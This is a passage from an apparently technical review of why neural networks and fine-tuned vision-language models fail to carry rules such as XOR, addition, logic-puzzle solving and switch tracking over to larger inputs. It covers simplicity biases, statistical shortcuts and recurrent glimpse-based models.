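A short program can solve three-digit XOR by counting the ones and looking up the answer in a table with entries for 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the table doesn't cover longer inputs with more than three ones. Only six of the 32 five-digit rows have that many, so the program would still get at least 26 rows (81%) right. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored at chance on five digits, so unless it misread many of the digits, it probably wasn't counting ones.

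Abbe and colleagues reply that the AND result is a boundary case, in which every input bit matters to the target. In their tests on four-bit parity with one frozen bit, a transformer almost recovered the true function when the input contained only those four bits. When they added a few irrelevant bits, the transformer returned to the minimum-degree solution. On two-bit parity with one missing combination, however, the bias toward that solution was strong even without irrelevant bits. Zhou and colleagues say that neither account applies everywhere and that the AND result doesn't hold for ordinary multi-layer networks, and they don't regard their result as a refutation.

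It is hard to say which side of this boundary a VLM falls on. Every digit in the picture matters, as in the AND task, but many background patches don't.

A third measure of simplicity, sensitivity, fits both the AND result and the difficulty of parity. A function's sensitivity is the number of input bits whose reversal would change its output, averaged over all inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased toward low sensitivity and reports that the bias persists after training. The AND of 20 bits changes only between the all-ones input and the 20 inputs that differ from it by one bit, which makes it the least sensitive function that fits Zhou and colleagues' training data. Reversing any single bit changes five-bit parity. Parity is the most sensitive of the 16,777,216 functions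 that fit the padded XOR data, and it has the highest degree profile.

Besides the architecture, the activation function affects how strongly a network favours simple functions, according to *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026).

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 elements and tested them on up to 256, using three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position. Models generalised to the full length on AND and majority vote, but not on parity or binary addition. Different tasks needed different position encodings, and none of the seven theories they compared predicted all the results.

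Their networks failed to fit even the training data for parity. With eight bits and 65,536 examples, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%. A theory about which fitting function a network tends to learn therefore explains little about this result. The VLMs did fit three-digit XOR, but a table of eight rows was enough to do that.

The VLM results partly resemble the contrast between AND and parity. The shape-and-colour rule is a large AND over pairs of objects, and a model can apply it by searching for one pair that breaks the rule, much as a transformer computing AND searches for a 0. InternVL3.5 extended this rule to seven objects but did not extend XOR. But Qwen2.5-VL failed on the shape-and-colour rule too, so a short program is not enough for a model to extend a rule to larger scenes.

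### What pretraining adds

All of these experiments used networks trained from scratch. A VLM has a great deal of prior knowledge before fine-tuning, and in the experiments on digits and shapes the prompt stated the rule in English. The no-free-lunch theorem covers learners that have only the examples. A model that interpreted "the sum of these two numbers" correctly and followed it would need no five-digit training images.

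For addition, a closely related model had the necessary skill. Chen, Vergari and Zhao also tested Prism, in which the VLM only lists the numbers it sees and a separate language model works out the answer. They used the text-only Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters as the language model.

| Addition accuracy (%) | 3 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned VLM | 79.65 | 2.53 | 1.35 |
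| Prism, without fine-tuning | 50.22 | 46.21 | 30.69 |

On XOR, Prism scored between 50% and 52% at all three sizes. The text model apparently couldn't apply XOR reliably even to three digits under these conditions, so fine-tuning may have had no working XOR procedure to build on. But it is unclear why fine-tuning didn't build on addition.

As a toy example with the XOR functions, suppose a model's output is a·x₁x₂x₃ + b·x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, and pretraining has left it with a = 0 and b = 0.3, a weak bias towards the rule that works at every size. The two products are equal on padded three-digit rows, so training only pushes a + b towards 1. If both coefficients change at the same rate, each rises by 0.35, and the model ends with a = 0.35 and b = 0.65. Because b is larger than a, the output has the correct sign on every five-digit row. It would have the wrong sign on some of those rows only if a were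 larger than b.

Now suppose that a learns four times as fast. The model ends with a = 0.56 and b = 0.44, which fits the training data just as well but gives the wrong sign on half of all five-digit rows. The initial preference lasts only if the alternative solution isn't much easier to reach. In the VLM, the alternative might be a direct mapping from digit patches to answer tokens, specific to three columns. The initially preferred solution would be to read both numbers and then add them, which worked poorly from images before fine-tuning. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it on these models.

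In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita (2026) analyzes the same competition in diagonal linear networks, where each input feature has its own chain of weights. Anguita derives four regimes that differ in whether the network reuses pretrained features, learns new ones, or does both. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allow it to do both, which helps when the new task relies on a subset of the old features.

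*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) finds that the main bias inherited from pretraining depends on which features the pretrained network used and the signs of their coefficients, not on the coefficients' size. If this held for VLMs, even a weakly learned addition skill could steer fine-tuning. But neither result concerns inputs with extra dimensions, and a VLM is far from linear.

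Studies of real language models have reached different conclusions about what fine-tuning does. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists earlier reports that it strengthens an existing mechanism, adds a thin wrapper around abilities that stay in place, or bypasses an ability without deleting it. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) points out that some of the evidence for strengthening comes from tasks the model already did well, in one case with about 98% accuracy. The finding about strengthening may not apply to a model that starts out poor at a task, as Qwen2.5-VL did with sums in images.

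Pretraining can also speed up learning without determining what the model learns. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), models pretrained on language learned new mathematical concepts faster. But Altabaa and colleagues found that when large pretrained models had to answer without written reasoning, they failed on long majority-vote problems that small transformers trained for the task could solve.

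The timing of any loss would help to separate these explanations. The theory of inherited features in linear networks requires early stopping, ideally when the network has learned what was missing but has not yet begun to use spurious features. Validation on three-digit images alone can't reveal this point. If accuracy on five-digit addition first improved during fine-tuning and then collapsed, that would suggest that training strengthened the known procedure before a three-digit solution displaced it, whereas a decline from the first steps would suggest that fine-tuning never used the procedure. Tracking this would require only a few large scenes in the validation set and none in the training data.

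## How statistical features give high scores without the rule

A model can also score well without any exact procedure, by relying on properties of the input that usually go with the right answer. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues gathered many such cases under the name shortcut learning. One was a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays, which did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and could then make a reasonable guess from how common pneumonia was there.

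By their definition, a shortcut fails only when the data distribution changes. Most benchmarks draw their training and test data from the same distribution, so a high score doesn't show whether a model learned a shortcut or the intended solution.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example of a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these images by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three methods work on new images with the same layout. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when position no longer indicated shape.

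Geirhos and colleagues describe this as generalising in an unintended direction, because the network applied what it had learned about position to new images. They recommend checking whether a shortcut would explain a score before crediting a model with an ability such as reasoning. This is hard for photographs, because nobody can write down the intended solution for recognising a cow. Logic puzzles avoid the problem because the correct procedure is known.

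### Puzzles with a known solution

SimpleLogic is a set of logic puzzles by Zhang and colleagues. Each puzzle gives some facts about Alice, some rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a query. The label is True if the query follows from the facts and rules, and False otherwise. The properties come from a list of 150 adjectives whose meanings don't affect the label. In one example, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull. The puzzle has more than 60 rules, but three are enough to show that she is: if shiny, then tame; if tame, then friendly; if friendly, then dull. Its reasoning depth is therefore 3.

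A procedure called forward chaining solves every puzzle of this kind. It starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats until nothing new appears.

The version of BERT with hand-set parameters, mentioned earlier, carries out one round of forward chaining per layer. Its first layer converts each rule into a vector with room for three conditions and a conclusion, and fills any empty places with conditions that are always true. In each later layer, attention copies the truth value of every conclusion to the matching conditions in other rules. The copied value is at least 0.8 for a proved condition and at most 0.2 for an unproved one. If s is the sum of a rule's three values, the layer sets the truth value of its conclusion to

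10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

The result is 1 when all three conditions are proved, because s is then at least 2.4, and 0 when any condition is unproved, because s is then at most 2.2. The 12-layer network solved every puzzle up to depth 10, and the puzzles in the training experiments go no deeper than 6, so if a trained BERT fails on them, a lack of capacity can't be the reason.

### Two ways of drawing the same puzzles

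Drawing puzzles uniformly at random would be little use, because more than 99.99% of them would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote two other generators. The rule-first generator chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules a puzzle has, fills them in at random, then works out the label. The label-first generator marks each adjective True or False at random, then draws facts and rules that agree with these marks.

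Both generators can produce every puzzle in SimpleLogic, but with different probabilities. The training data therefore cover the whole test distribution, unlike in the VLM experiment, where no training image had five objects.

They produced 560,000 puzzles with each generator, spread evenly over depths 0 to 6, and trained BERT on part of each set. They also trained it on a mixture of puzzles from both generators and tested it on a variant of the label-first puzzles that tends to offer more alternative proofs.

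| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first variant | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

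At depth 6, the model trained on rule-first puzzles gets 95.5% of those puzzles right and 57.3% of the other kind. Training on both kinds removes this gap, but accuracy falls to 55.2% on the variant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT learned a function specific to its training distribution. They also report no sign that adding more kinds of puzzle would eventually teach it the correct procedure, although the evidence comes from only one mixture and one variant.

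On rule-first puzzles, the accuracy of the model trained on label-first puzzles drops to 53.0% at depth 2 and then rises to 69.2% at depth 6. A model that followed the proof steps and made occasional mistakes should do worse on longer proofs, so this one was probably using something else.

### Why the number of rules predicts the label

Logical proof has a property called monotonicity, which means that adding facts or rules never invalidates a proof. Suppose we take a random puzzle with r rules and add another random rule. Everything that was provable before is still provable, and the query may become provable too. So

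P(True | r + 1 rules) ≥ P(True | r rules)

as long as the generator draws the extra rule without regard to the label. In the rule-first data, 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules are True, compared with 92.7% of puzzles with 80 rules. A model could therefore do much better than chance on long puzzles by estimating their length.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the pattern should appear in any dataset not built to avoid it. They found a similar trend in uniformly drawn puzzles and in those from the label-first generator, even though that generator fixes the labels before drawing any rules and so doesn't satisfy the condition above. The exact relationship between the number of rules and the label differs between the three distributions, so a model that has learned it from one kind of puzzle will make errors on the others.

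Extra facts also make a proof more likely, while rules with more conditions make it less likely, because all the conditions must hold before a rule applies. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the average number of adjectives per rule, counting each fact as a rule with one adjective. Features can also be combined, and some may be too complicated for anyone to think of.

### Removing one feature, then several

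To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-first data. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded puzzles with the more common label until half were True and half False. To keep the dataset's size and distribution of rule counts the same, they generated 5.6 million puzzles, ten times as many as before. They left the roughly 10% of puzzles with more than 80 rules unbalanced, because balancing up to 110 rules would have required generating more than 100 times the original number.

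At depth 6, the results were as follows.

| Training puzzles | Rule-first test | Balanced test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The model trained on the original data loses 7.2 points on the balanced test. Some of this drop, but only about a third, may occur because the balanced puzzles are harder, since they include more False puzzles with many rules to check. The model trained on balanced data also does 2.6 points worse on the balanced test than on the original one. Zhang and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say that only the first model's use of the number of rules can explain its drop.

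Balanced training also raises accuracy on label-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. This is the best evidence in the study that a statistical feature was hindering generalisation, because balancing changed how often the feature agreed with the label without changing the correct procedure. But the balanced model still does almost 29 points worse on label-first puzzles than on rule-first ones, compared with about 38 points for the original model. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as the many statistical features that remained.

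Balancing several features together quickly becomes expensive. If the rarer label makes up a share q of the puzzles with a certain property, balancing keeps those puzzles and an equal number with the other label. This is a share of 2q, so the generator has to produce at least 1/(2q) times as many puzzles as the experiment needs. Zhang and colleagues worked out three cases:

- Among rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are True, so balancing them takes 5.5 times the data.
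- If the average number of adjectives per rule also lies between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5% are True and it takes 20 times the data.
- If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are True and it takes 55.6 times the data.

These are minimum costs, since each covers a single combination of values and others may be more lopsided.

These drawbacks come from discarding puzzles, though, and a generator could avoid them by building matched pairs. It could take a True puzzle and delete one rule that every proof of the query uses, which gives a False puzzle with almost the same counts. Such pairs would balance many features at once, including some that nobody has identified. But puzzles in which a single deletion breaks every proof would be overrepresented, and a model might learn to exploit that instead.

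BERT has only about 110 million parameters, and larger models may reason differently. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) analysed models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families on 11 kinds of logical rule. They conclude that models in all three families solve the problems through the same kind of structured process, organised by layer. This counts against the idea that transformers solve logic problems only through surface statistics. However, the problems take just one or two steps, and even BERT, after training on rule-first puzzles, got 99.3% of the label-first ones right at depth 2.

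### The same effect in pictures of shapes

The effect is reversed for the rule that objects of the same shape must share a colour. Adding an object can make a True scene False but never a False scene True, so the share of True scenes falls as scenes get larger.

We can calculate how fast it falls if the generator picks each object's shape and colour at random from three of each. Suppose a scene has m objects and k different shapes. The first object of each shape can have any colour, but the other m − k objects must each match an earlier one, which happens with probability 1/3. So

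P(True | m objects, k shapes) = (1/3)^(m − k)

There are 729 scenes with three objects. In 162 of them, all three shapes differ, and all are True. Another 486 contain two shapes, and a third of these (162) are True. In the remaining 81, all the objects have the same shape, and a ninth of these (9) are True. That makes 333 True scenes. The same calculation for larger scenes gives the following shares of True scenes.

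| Objects | True scenes | All scenes | Share True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | 729 | 45.7% |
| 5 | 4,869 | 59,049 | 8.2% |
| 7 | 52,173 | 4,782,969 | 1.1% |

Scene size is therefore a statistical feature of this task, just as the number of rules is in SimpleLogic. In this task, 77.8% of two-object scenes are True. If a dataset contained equal numbers of two-object and five-object scenes, a model could be right 84.8% of the time by answering True for two objects and False for five, without using any information about shape or colour.

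Mixing scene sizes in training to help a model generalise also introduces this feature if the objects are chosen at random. A generator can avoid it by making half the scenes of each size True. To build a True scene, it only has to choose one colour for each shape before placing the objects.

Every training image in the VLM experiment contained three objects, so the model can't have learned to predict the label from scene size. Any statistical feature it used must have varied among three-object scenes.

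### A shortcut that is perfect on three objects

The number of different shapes is one such feature. A model could answer True whenever all three shapes are present and False otherwise, without using colour. On random three-object scenes, it would be right 76.5% of the time.

With a small addition, this shortcut gets every three-object scene right. If all three shapes are present, the model answers True; if not, it compares the colours of objects that share a shape. When three objects have three different shapes, there is nothing to compare, so True is always correct. In larger scenes, some shape always occurs more than once, but the shortcut skips the comparison in most of them because all three shapes are present.

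The table shows how these methods would score, assuming perfect vision. "Random" means every scene is equally likely, and "half True" means half the test scenes are drawn at random from the True scenes and half from the False ones.

| Method | Test scenes | Size 3 | Size 5 | Size 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer False | random | 54.3 | 91.8 | 98.9 |
| Always answer False | half True | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
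| True if all three shapes are present, otherwise False | random | 76.5 | 43.7 | 18.4 |
| True if all three shapes are present, otherwise False | half True | 74.3 | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| True if all three shapes are present, otherwise compare colours | random | 100 | 45.1 | 18.4 |
| True if all three shapes are present, otherwise compare colours | half True | 100 | 70.1 | 58.8 |

Balancing the three-object training data can't remove this shortcut. In SimpleLogic, puzzles with many rules are sometimes False, so Zhang and colleagues could collect enough False examples by generating more data. But three-object scenes with three different shapes are never False, so the rarer label's share stays at q = 0 however much data is generated. Counterexamples first appear with four objects, when at least two must have the same shape. Two thirds of random four-object scenes that contain all three shapes are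 False, so even a modest number of them in training would penalise the shortcut.

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL scored 99.97%, 64.28% and 57.76% on the three sizes. On a test set where half the scenes are True, a model that followed the shortcut perfectly would score 100%, 70.1% and 58.8%. This similarity is weak evidence that Qwen2.5-VL uses the shortcut, since many other flawed methods would also score between 50% and 70% on larger scenes. But if it does, nearly all its mistakes should be on False scenes that contain all three shapes, which researchers could check using the released model and test images.

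### How the label shares affect the published scores

The share of True scenes in the published test sets is unknown, but Chen and colleagues say they chose shapes and colours at random. If they drew every object independently and kept every scene, the shares should be close to 45.7%, 8.2% and 1.1%. If the generator balanced the labels, all three would be 50%. The interpretation of the accuracies depends heavily on which method they used.

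Whether the test used balanced labels or random scenes matters most for InternVL3.5, which kept 95.30% accuracy on five objects and 97.67% on seven. If the labels were balanced, these scores would show that it applies the rule to larger scenes almost perfectly. If the scenes were random, always answering False would score 91.8% on five objects and 98.9% on seven. InternVL3.5 would then be only slightly better than that on five objects and worse on seven, where it made about 70 mistakes instead of about 33.

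Qwen2.5-VL's 57.76% accuracy on seven objects would look worse if the test scenes were random. The model made about 1,270 mistakes on 3,000 scenes, but only about 33 of those scenes would be True. Almost all the mistakes would therefore be False scenes that it called True, and these would make up at least two in five of the False scenes. With balanced labels, the same accuracy would be slightly better than chance.

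The accuracies alone don't show which reading is right. Anyone can count the labels in the released test sets, and reporting accuracy separately for True and False scenes would make the results much easier to interpret.

### How well the explanation fits the three tasks

Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning "may only learn some statistical features", citing the loss of accuracy on larger scenes, but their experiment doesn't test this. Zhang and colleagues removed a feature from BERT's training data and measured what changed. Nobody has done the same for the VLMs fine-tuned on three-object scenes, so it is still a hypothesis that these models rely on statistical features.

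The near-perfect scores also limit which features the model could be using. A property that only correlates with the label should produce some mistakes even on familiar data. Zhang and colleagues make this point about BERT, which never quite reached 100% on rule-first puzzles at any depth. Qwen2.5-VL made one mistake in 3,000 on shape and colour, so the number of shapes alone can't explain its score. It must have learned something that gives the right answer for almost all three-object scenes, such as the perfect shortcut above, a table of all 729 scenes, or the rule itself, with some other weakness causing its failures on crowded images.

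Partial features help even less with XOR, because ignoring even one digit reduces accuracy to chance. A feature must depend on all three digits to be informative. One such feature is whether zeros outnumber ones. Answering 1 whenever they do is right for 75% of three-digit rows, but for only 31% of five-digit rows, where the correlation reverses, and 66% of seven-digit rows. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL scored 99.83% on three digits, so it must have combined all three almost exactly, which fits a memorised table better than a loose correlation.

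A loose correlation could also help the model predict parts of the answer. For instance, the leading digits of the two numbers show roughly how large the sum is. But an answer counts as correct only if the whole sum is right, so a rough estimate can't explain 79.65% accuracy on three-digit numbers.

### Features that vision-language models do use

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that VLMs rely on misleading features in ordinary photographs. The study began with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers looked for mistakes that a misleading feature might explain. For example, an umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining even though the sun is visible.

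For each suspected feature, they generated ten images with it and ten without it, keeping the question and the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three VLMs scored 30 points or more lower on the images with the feature. A few of these cases may have passed by chance, because each group had only ten images and a drop in any one of the three models was enough, but the comparison isolates the feature much better than a drop in overall accuracy would.

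They then fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL that Chen and colleagues used. The table shows its accuracy on original photographs with misleading features that were absent from training, and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen misleading features | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.20 | 81.20 |
| Ordinary images | 34.40 | 79.84 |
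| Generated images with misleading features | 78.40 | 67.20 |
| Mixture of both | 64.80 | 74.48 |

Fine-tuning on images with misleading features more than doubled the model's accuracy on new images of this kind, while fine-tuning on ordinary images made little difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring the dominant cue and attending to the whole scene. They take the loss of 14 points on ordinary questions as a sign that some of VLMs' usual accuracy comes from shortcuts.

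But the results also fit a second explanation, that the training taught the model a new shortcut. In every generated training image, an obvious feature pointed to a wrong answer, so the model could lower its loss by avoiding whichever answer the most prominent feature pointed to. This would raise accuracy on new misleading images and lower it on ordinary ones, where the most prominent feature usually points to the right answer.

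## Processing the whole image at once instead of step by step

Computing the XOR of a row takes only one bit of memory, however long the row is. Start with s₀ = 0, let xₜ be the digit at position t, and repeat

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ ⊕ xₜ

until the row ends. For "10110" the running result is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last value is the answer. This is state tracking in its simplest form. The update has four cases (two states times two digits), and rows of three digits already contain all four. A network that learned them and kept applying them would have nothing new to learn for a row of five or fifty.

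A recurrent neural network is built this way. It keeps a vector hₜ as its state and applies one function g at every step,

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, uₜ),

where uₜ is the new input. The LSTM is a widely used version. A transformer that answers directly, without written steps, instead sends the whole input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. It has as many layers for 300 digits as for three, and nothing in its design makes one layer repeat what the layer below it did.

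### Shortcuts that skip the steps

A transformer can still get the right answer without going through the steps in order. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers do this when simulating automata. An automaton has a finite set of states and a rule, qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ), that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the sequence length. Unlike the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues describe, these can be correct on every input.

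One such solution combines symbols in pairs. For XOR, the digit 0 means "keep the state" and 1 means "flip it", and any two of these instructions combine into one. Eight digits become four instructions, then two, then one, so three rounds are enough. Doubling the length adds only one round. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can handle every finite automaton this way. For XOR, a transformer needs only one layer, because attention adds up the ones at all positions at once and the rest of the layer turns the total into "odd" or "even".

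The last step is the weak point because an ordinary network has no built-in notion of odd and even, so it has to learn the answer for each total separately. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata, and the best of 20 runs got over 99% accuracy on new sequences for every automaton. But a random row of 100 binary digits has between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8% of the time, so other totals rarely came up. When they changed the share of ones in the test sequences, the transformers became less accurate on XOR and did worst on totals that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the model had seen all of them, helped but didn't solve the problem. An LSTM kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

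So a solution that is exact in principle can also become a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because the network learns it only for the totals in its training data.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* They define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give usable information about the label. They conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if this number stays constant as inputs grow. Under technical assumptions about the network and its training, they prove that learning fails for one task with high globality, distinguishing one long cycle in a graph from three shorter ones.

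The number of ones in a string of bits determines their XOR, so the task is easy under the definition. Images come with no such count, so *Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out and measures globality in image patches. If a picture shows ten switches, each in its own patch, and the label is the XOR of their states, seeing nine of them gives no information about the label, because the tenth can flip it.

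They also compared tasks by hiding random patches during both training and testing. A pretrained network still classified ordinary photographs well with 90% of the patches hidden, but it could no longer learn to classify whether 12 nodes formed one cycle or two once 30% of the patches were hidden.

High globality makes a task hard to learn, which is a different problem from failing on larger scenes after learning small ones. The fine-tuned VLMs learned XOR on three digits easily. Lowering the globality also doesn't guarantee length generalisation. Abbe and colleagues show that a transformer learns XOR easily when it writes out the running result after every bit, so that each step depends on only two earlier tokens. But when they trained a model to trace six-step paths through a graph, it failed on twelve-step paths, even though the graphs had the same number of nodes and the model wrote down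 every step.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) gives another reason for the difficulty. Transformers that fit functions as sensitive as XOR must be at very steep minima of the loss, where small changes to the weights cause large errors. The minima for XOR get steeper as inputs get longer, while the steepness for majority vote hardly changes.

### Following switches with small glimpses

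Madan and colleagues applied these ideas to images. In their parity task, a picture contains randomly placed switches, and the model must say whether an odd number of them are pressed. In the state-machine task from the first section, the model follows arrows between switches. Unpressed switches move a number one step, modulo 3, and pressed switches reverse the direction.

Suppose the number starts at 0, the direction is up, and the path has six switches.

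| Switch | Number afterwards | Direction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | up |
| 1: unpressed | 1 | up |
| 2: pressed | 1 | down |
| 3: unpressed | 0 | down |
| 4: unpressed | 2 | down |
| 5: pressed | 2 | up |
| 6: unpressed | 0 | up |

The answer is 0. If the two pressed switches came last, the number would go up four times and end at 1, so order matters, unlike in the parity task. The full state is a number and a direction, which gives six combinations. With two kinds of switch, the update rule therefore has 12 cases. A model can learn all of them from short paths.

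This task also has a parallel solution. It assigns each unpressed switch +1 if the number of pressed switches before it is even and −1 if it is odd, then adds these values and reduces the total modulo 3. In the example, the counts are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Arithmetic modulo 3 keeps the state familiar for a model that works step by step, but the parallel solution still produces unfamiliar counts and sums on longer paths.

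Training images had 2 to 10 switches on a canvas of 1,200 by 800 pixels, and the harder test images had up to 20. The main comparison was between two models:

- **The glimpse model** is an LSTM that never receives the whole picture at full resolution. At each step it gets a small sharp crop and a crop four times as wide, shrunk to the same 80 by 80 pixels. It updates its state and chooses where to look next, or stops and answers.
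- **The ordinary VLM** is the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on the full image. Its target text included the positions that the glimpse model was trained to visit, so that both models had similar supervision.

Both models did well with up to 10 switches. Beyond that, the VLM's accuracy fell sharply as switches were added, while the glimpse model stayed accurate. The glimpse model also stayed accurate when the canvas resolution differed from training. Its scoring was slightly stricter, since it got no credit for a correct answer if it had skipped a switch.

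Madan and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without fine-tuning. They explained the rule in the prompt and asked the models to reason before answering. Both models did worse as the canvas became more complex. Often the models missed switches or misread arrows, but in other cases they seemed to read the picture correctly and then lose track of the state.

A simpler version of the parity task is close to XOR on a row of digits. The picture is a horizontal strip of white and grey blocks, one per bit, with a black block at the end. Here too, a recurrent model with a local view handled much longer strips than those in its training data, but a model that took in the whole strip did not.

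### What access to the full image changes

The glimpse model differs from the VLM in many ways besides its view of the image, so Madan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on the parity task, changing only the recurrent network's visual input. One version received the full sharp image at every step, another received the full image plus the small crops, and a third received only the usual glimpses. All three did about equally well on numbers of switches seen in training. Both versions with the full image got much worse on larger numbers.

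The combined model's failure is more surprising, because it had everything the successful model needed. Madan and colleagues conclude that the full image let the network learn a shortcut during training. They may be right, but the network may instead have learned the correct update and then failed on larger scenes because part of its input was unfamiliar. A small crop around a switch looks much the same whether the canvas holds 10 switches or 20, but an image of the whole canvas looks more crowded with 20. One could test the two explanations by giving the combined model crops from a 20-switch scene together with a full image of a 10-switch scene. If its answers followed the crops, that would be evidence against the shortcut explanation.

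Crop size also matters. A larger crop can contain several switches, which the network can combine in parallel, and a very small one makes it hard to find the next switch. When Madan and colleagues divided accuracy by the average number of steps, the best outer crop was four times as wide as the inner one, at a resolution of 80 by 80. This measure depends on speed as well as accuracy, so it doesn't show which setting generalises best.

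Small views alone were not enough. Another experiment gave several architectures identical sequences of glimpses from the state-machine task, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one with the VLM. Only the networks with a strict, nonlinear recurrent update remained accurate on longer paths. Transformers failed, and so did Mamba and xLSTM, two newer designs that also read their input in sequence.

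Even without the arrows, the model could handle more switches than in training. In this variant of the parity task, it had to find the switches itself and could zoom in and out. But it also put a black dot on each switch it had visited, and the dots stayed on the canvas and appeared in later glimpses. Because the dots showed where the model had been, the network had to remember little more than the running result.

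### When a view of everything helps

Searching for a red L among other letters, a task also described in the first section, doesn't require updating a running result. Madan and colleagues enlarged the canvas as they added distractors, to reduce overlap. On this task, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL generalized to larger scenes much better than the glimpse model did.

This is evidence against any general claim that VLMs can't handle more objects than they saw in training. It also fits the earlier results, in which InternVL3.5 seemed to extend the shape-and-colour rule to larger scenes but did not extend XOR.

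Reading roots off a plot lies in between. The question names a function and a subplot, and the model must find every x-value where the curve crosses zero. Madan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 20,000 images with up to six subplots and six roots. They compared the ordinary model with a version that could also request sharp crops of 200 by 200 pixels. They trained both on the same written search steps. In the table, both versions see the full 1,200 by 800 image.

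| Test images | Full image only | Full image and local crops |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 57.24 | 82.26 |
| 7 to 9 subplots | 50.12 | 77.24 |
| 7 to 10 roots | 32.63 | 67.12 |
| More of both | 35.53 | 57.46 |

With more roots, the ordinary model loses 43% of its score and the model with crops loses 18%. When the subplot contains at least two functions, the gap is much wider. The ordinary model falls from 26.63 to 1.06, while the model with crops falls only from 67.01 to 63.66. The crops also nearly doubled accuracy when both models had the same budget for processing images, so extra computation doesn't explain the advantage.

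Madan and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result for more roots. Going from six roots to between seven and ten is a modest step, and they take the gains mainly as evidence that the model needed a sharper view. The scoring is another reason for caution, because it measures only the share of reported roots that are correct. A model that reported three of ten roots and got all three right would receive full marks, so a high score doesn't show that the model found all the roots.

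The plot results are also somewhat at odds with the switch experiment. The model with crops is a transformer that sees the whole image. Increasing the resolution of its full view from 480 by 320 pixels to 1,200 by 800 improved its score from 74.50 to 82.26 on familiar plots and from 61.62 to 67.12 on plots with more roots.

### Whether small glimpses are necessary

Madan and colleagues conclude with three hypotheses: local perception is necessary for generalising to larger problems, recurrence is necessary, and the two together are sufficient. Other experiments contradict the claim that local perception is strictly necessary.

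In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) modified a pretrained VLM, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, to track a ball hidden under one of three identical cups. The model always sees entire frames, and must say where the ball ends up after the cups have changed places many times. Normally, an attention layer stores information about earlier frames computed from its input. In the modified model, once a group of frames has passed, the layer stores information computed from its own output instead, so it can update its last result with the next swap.

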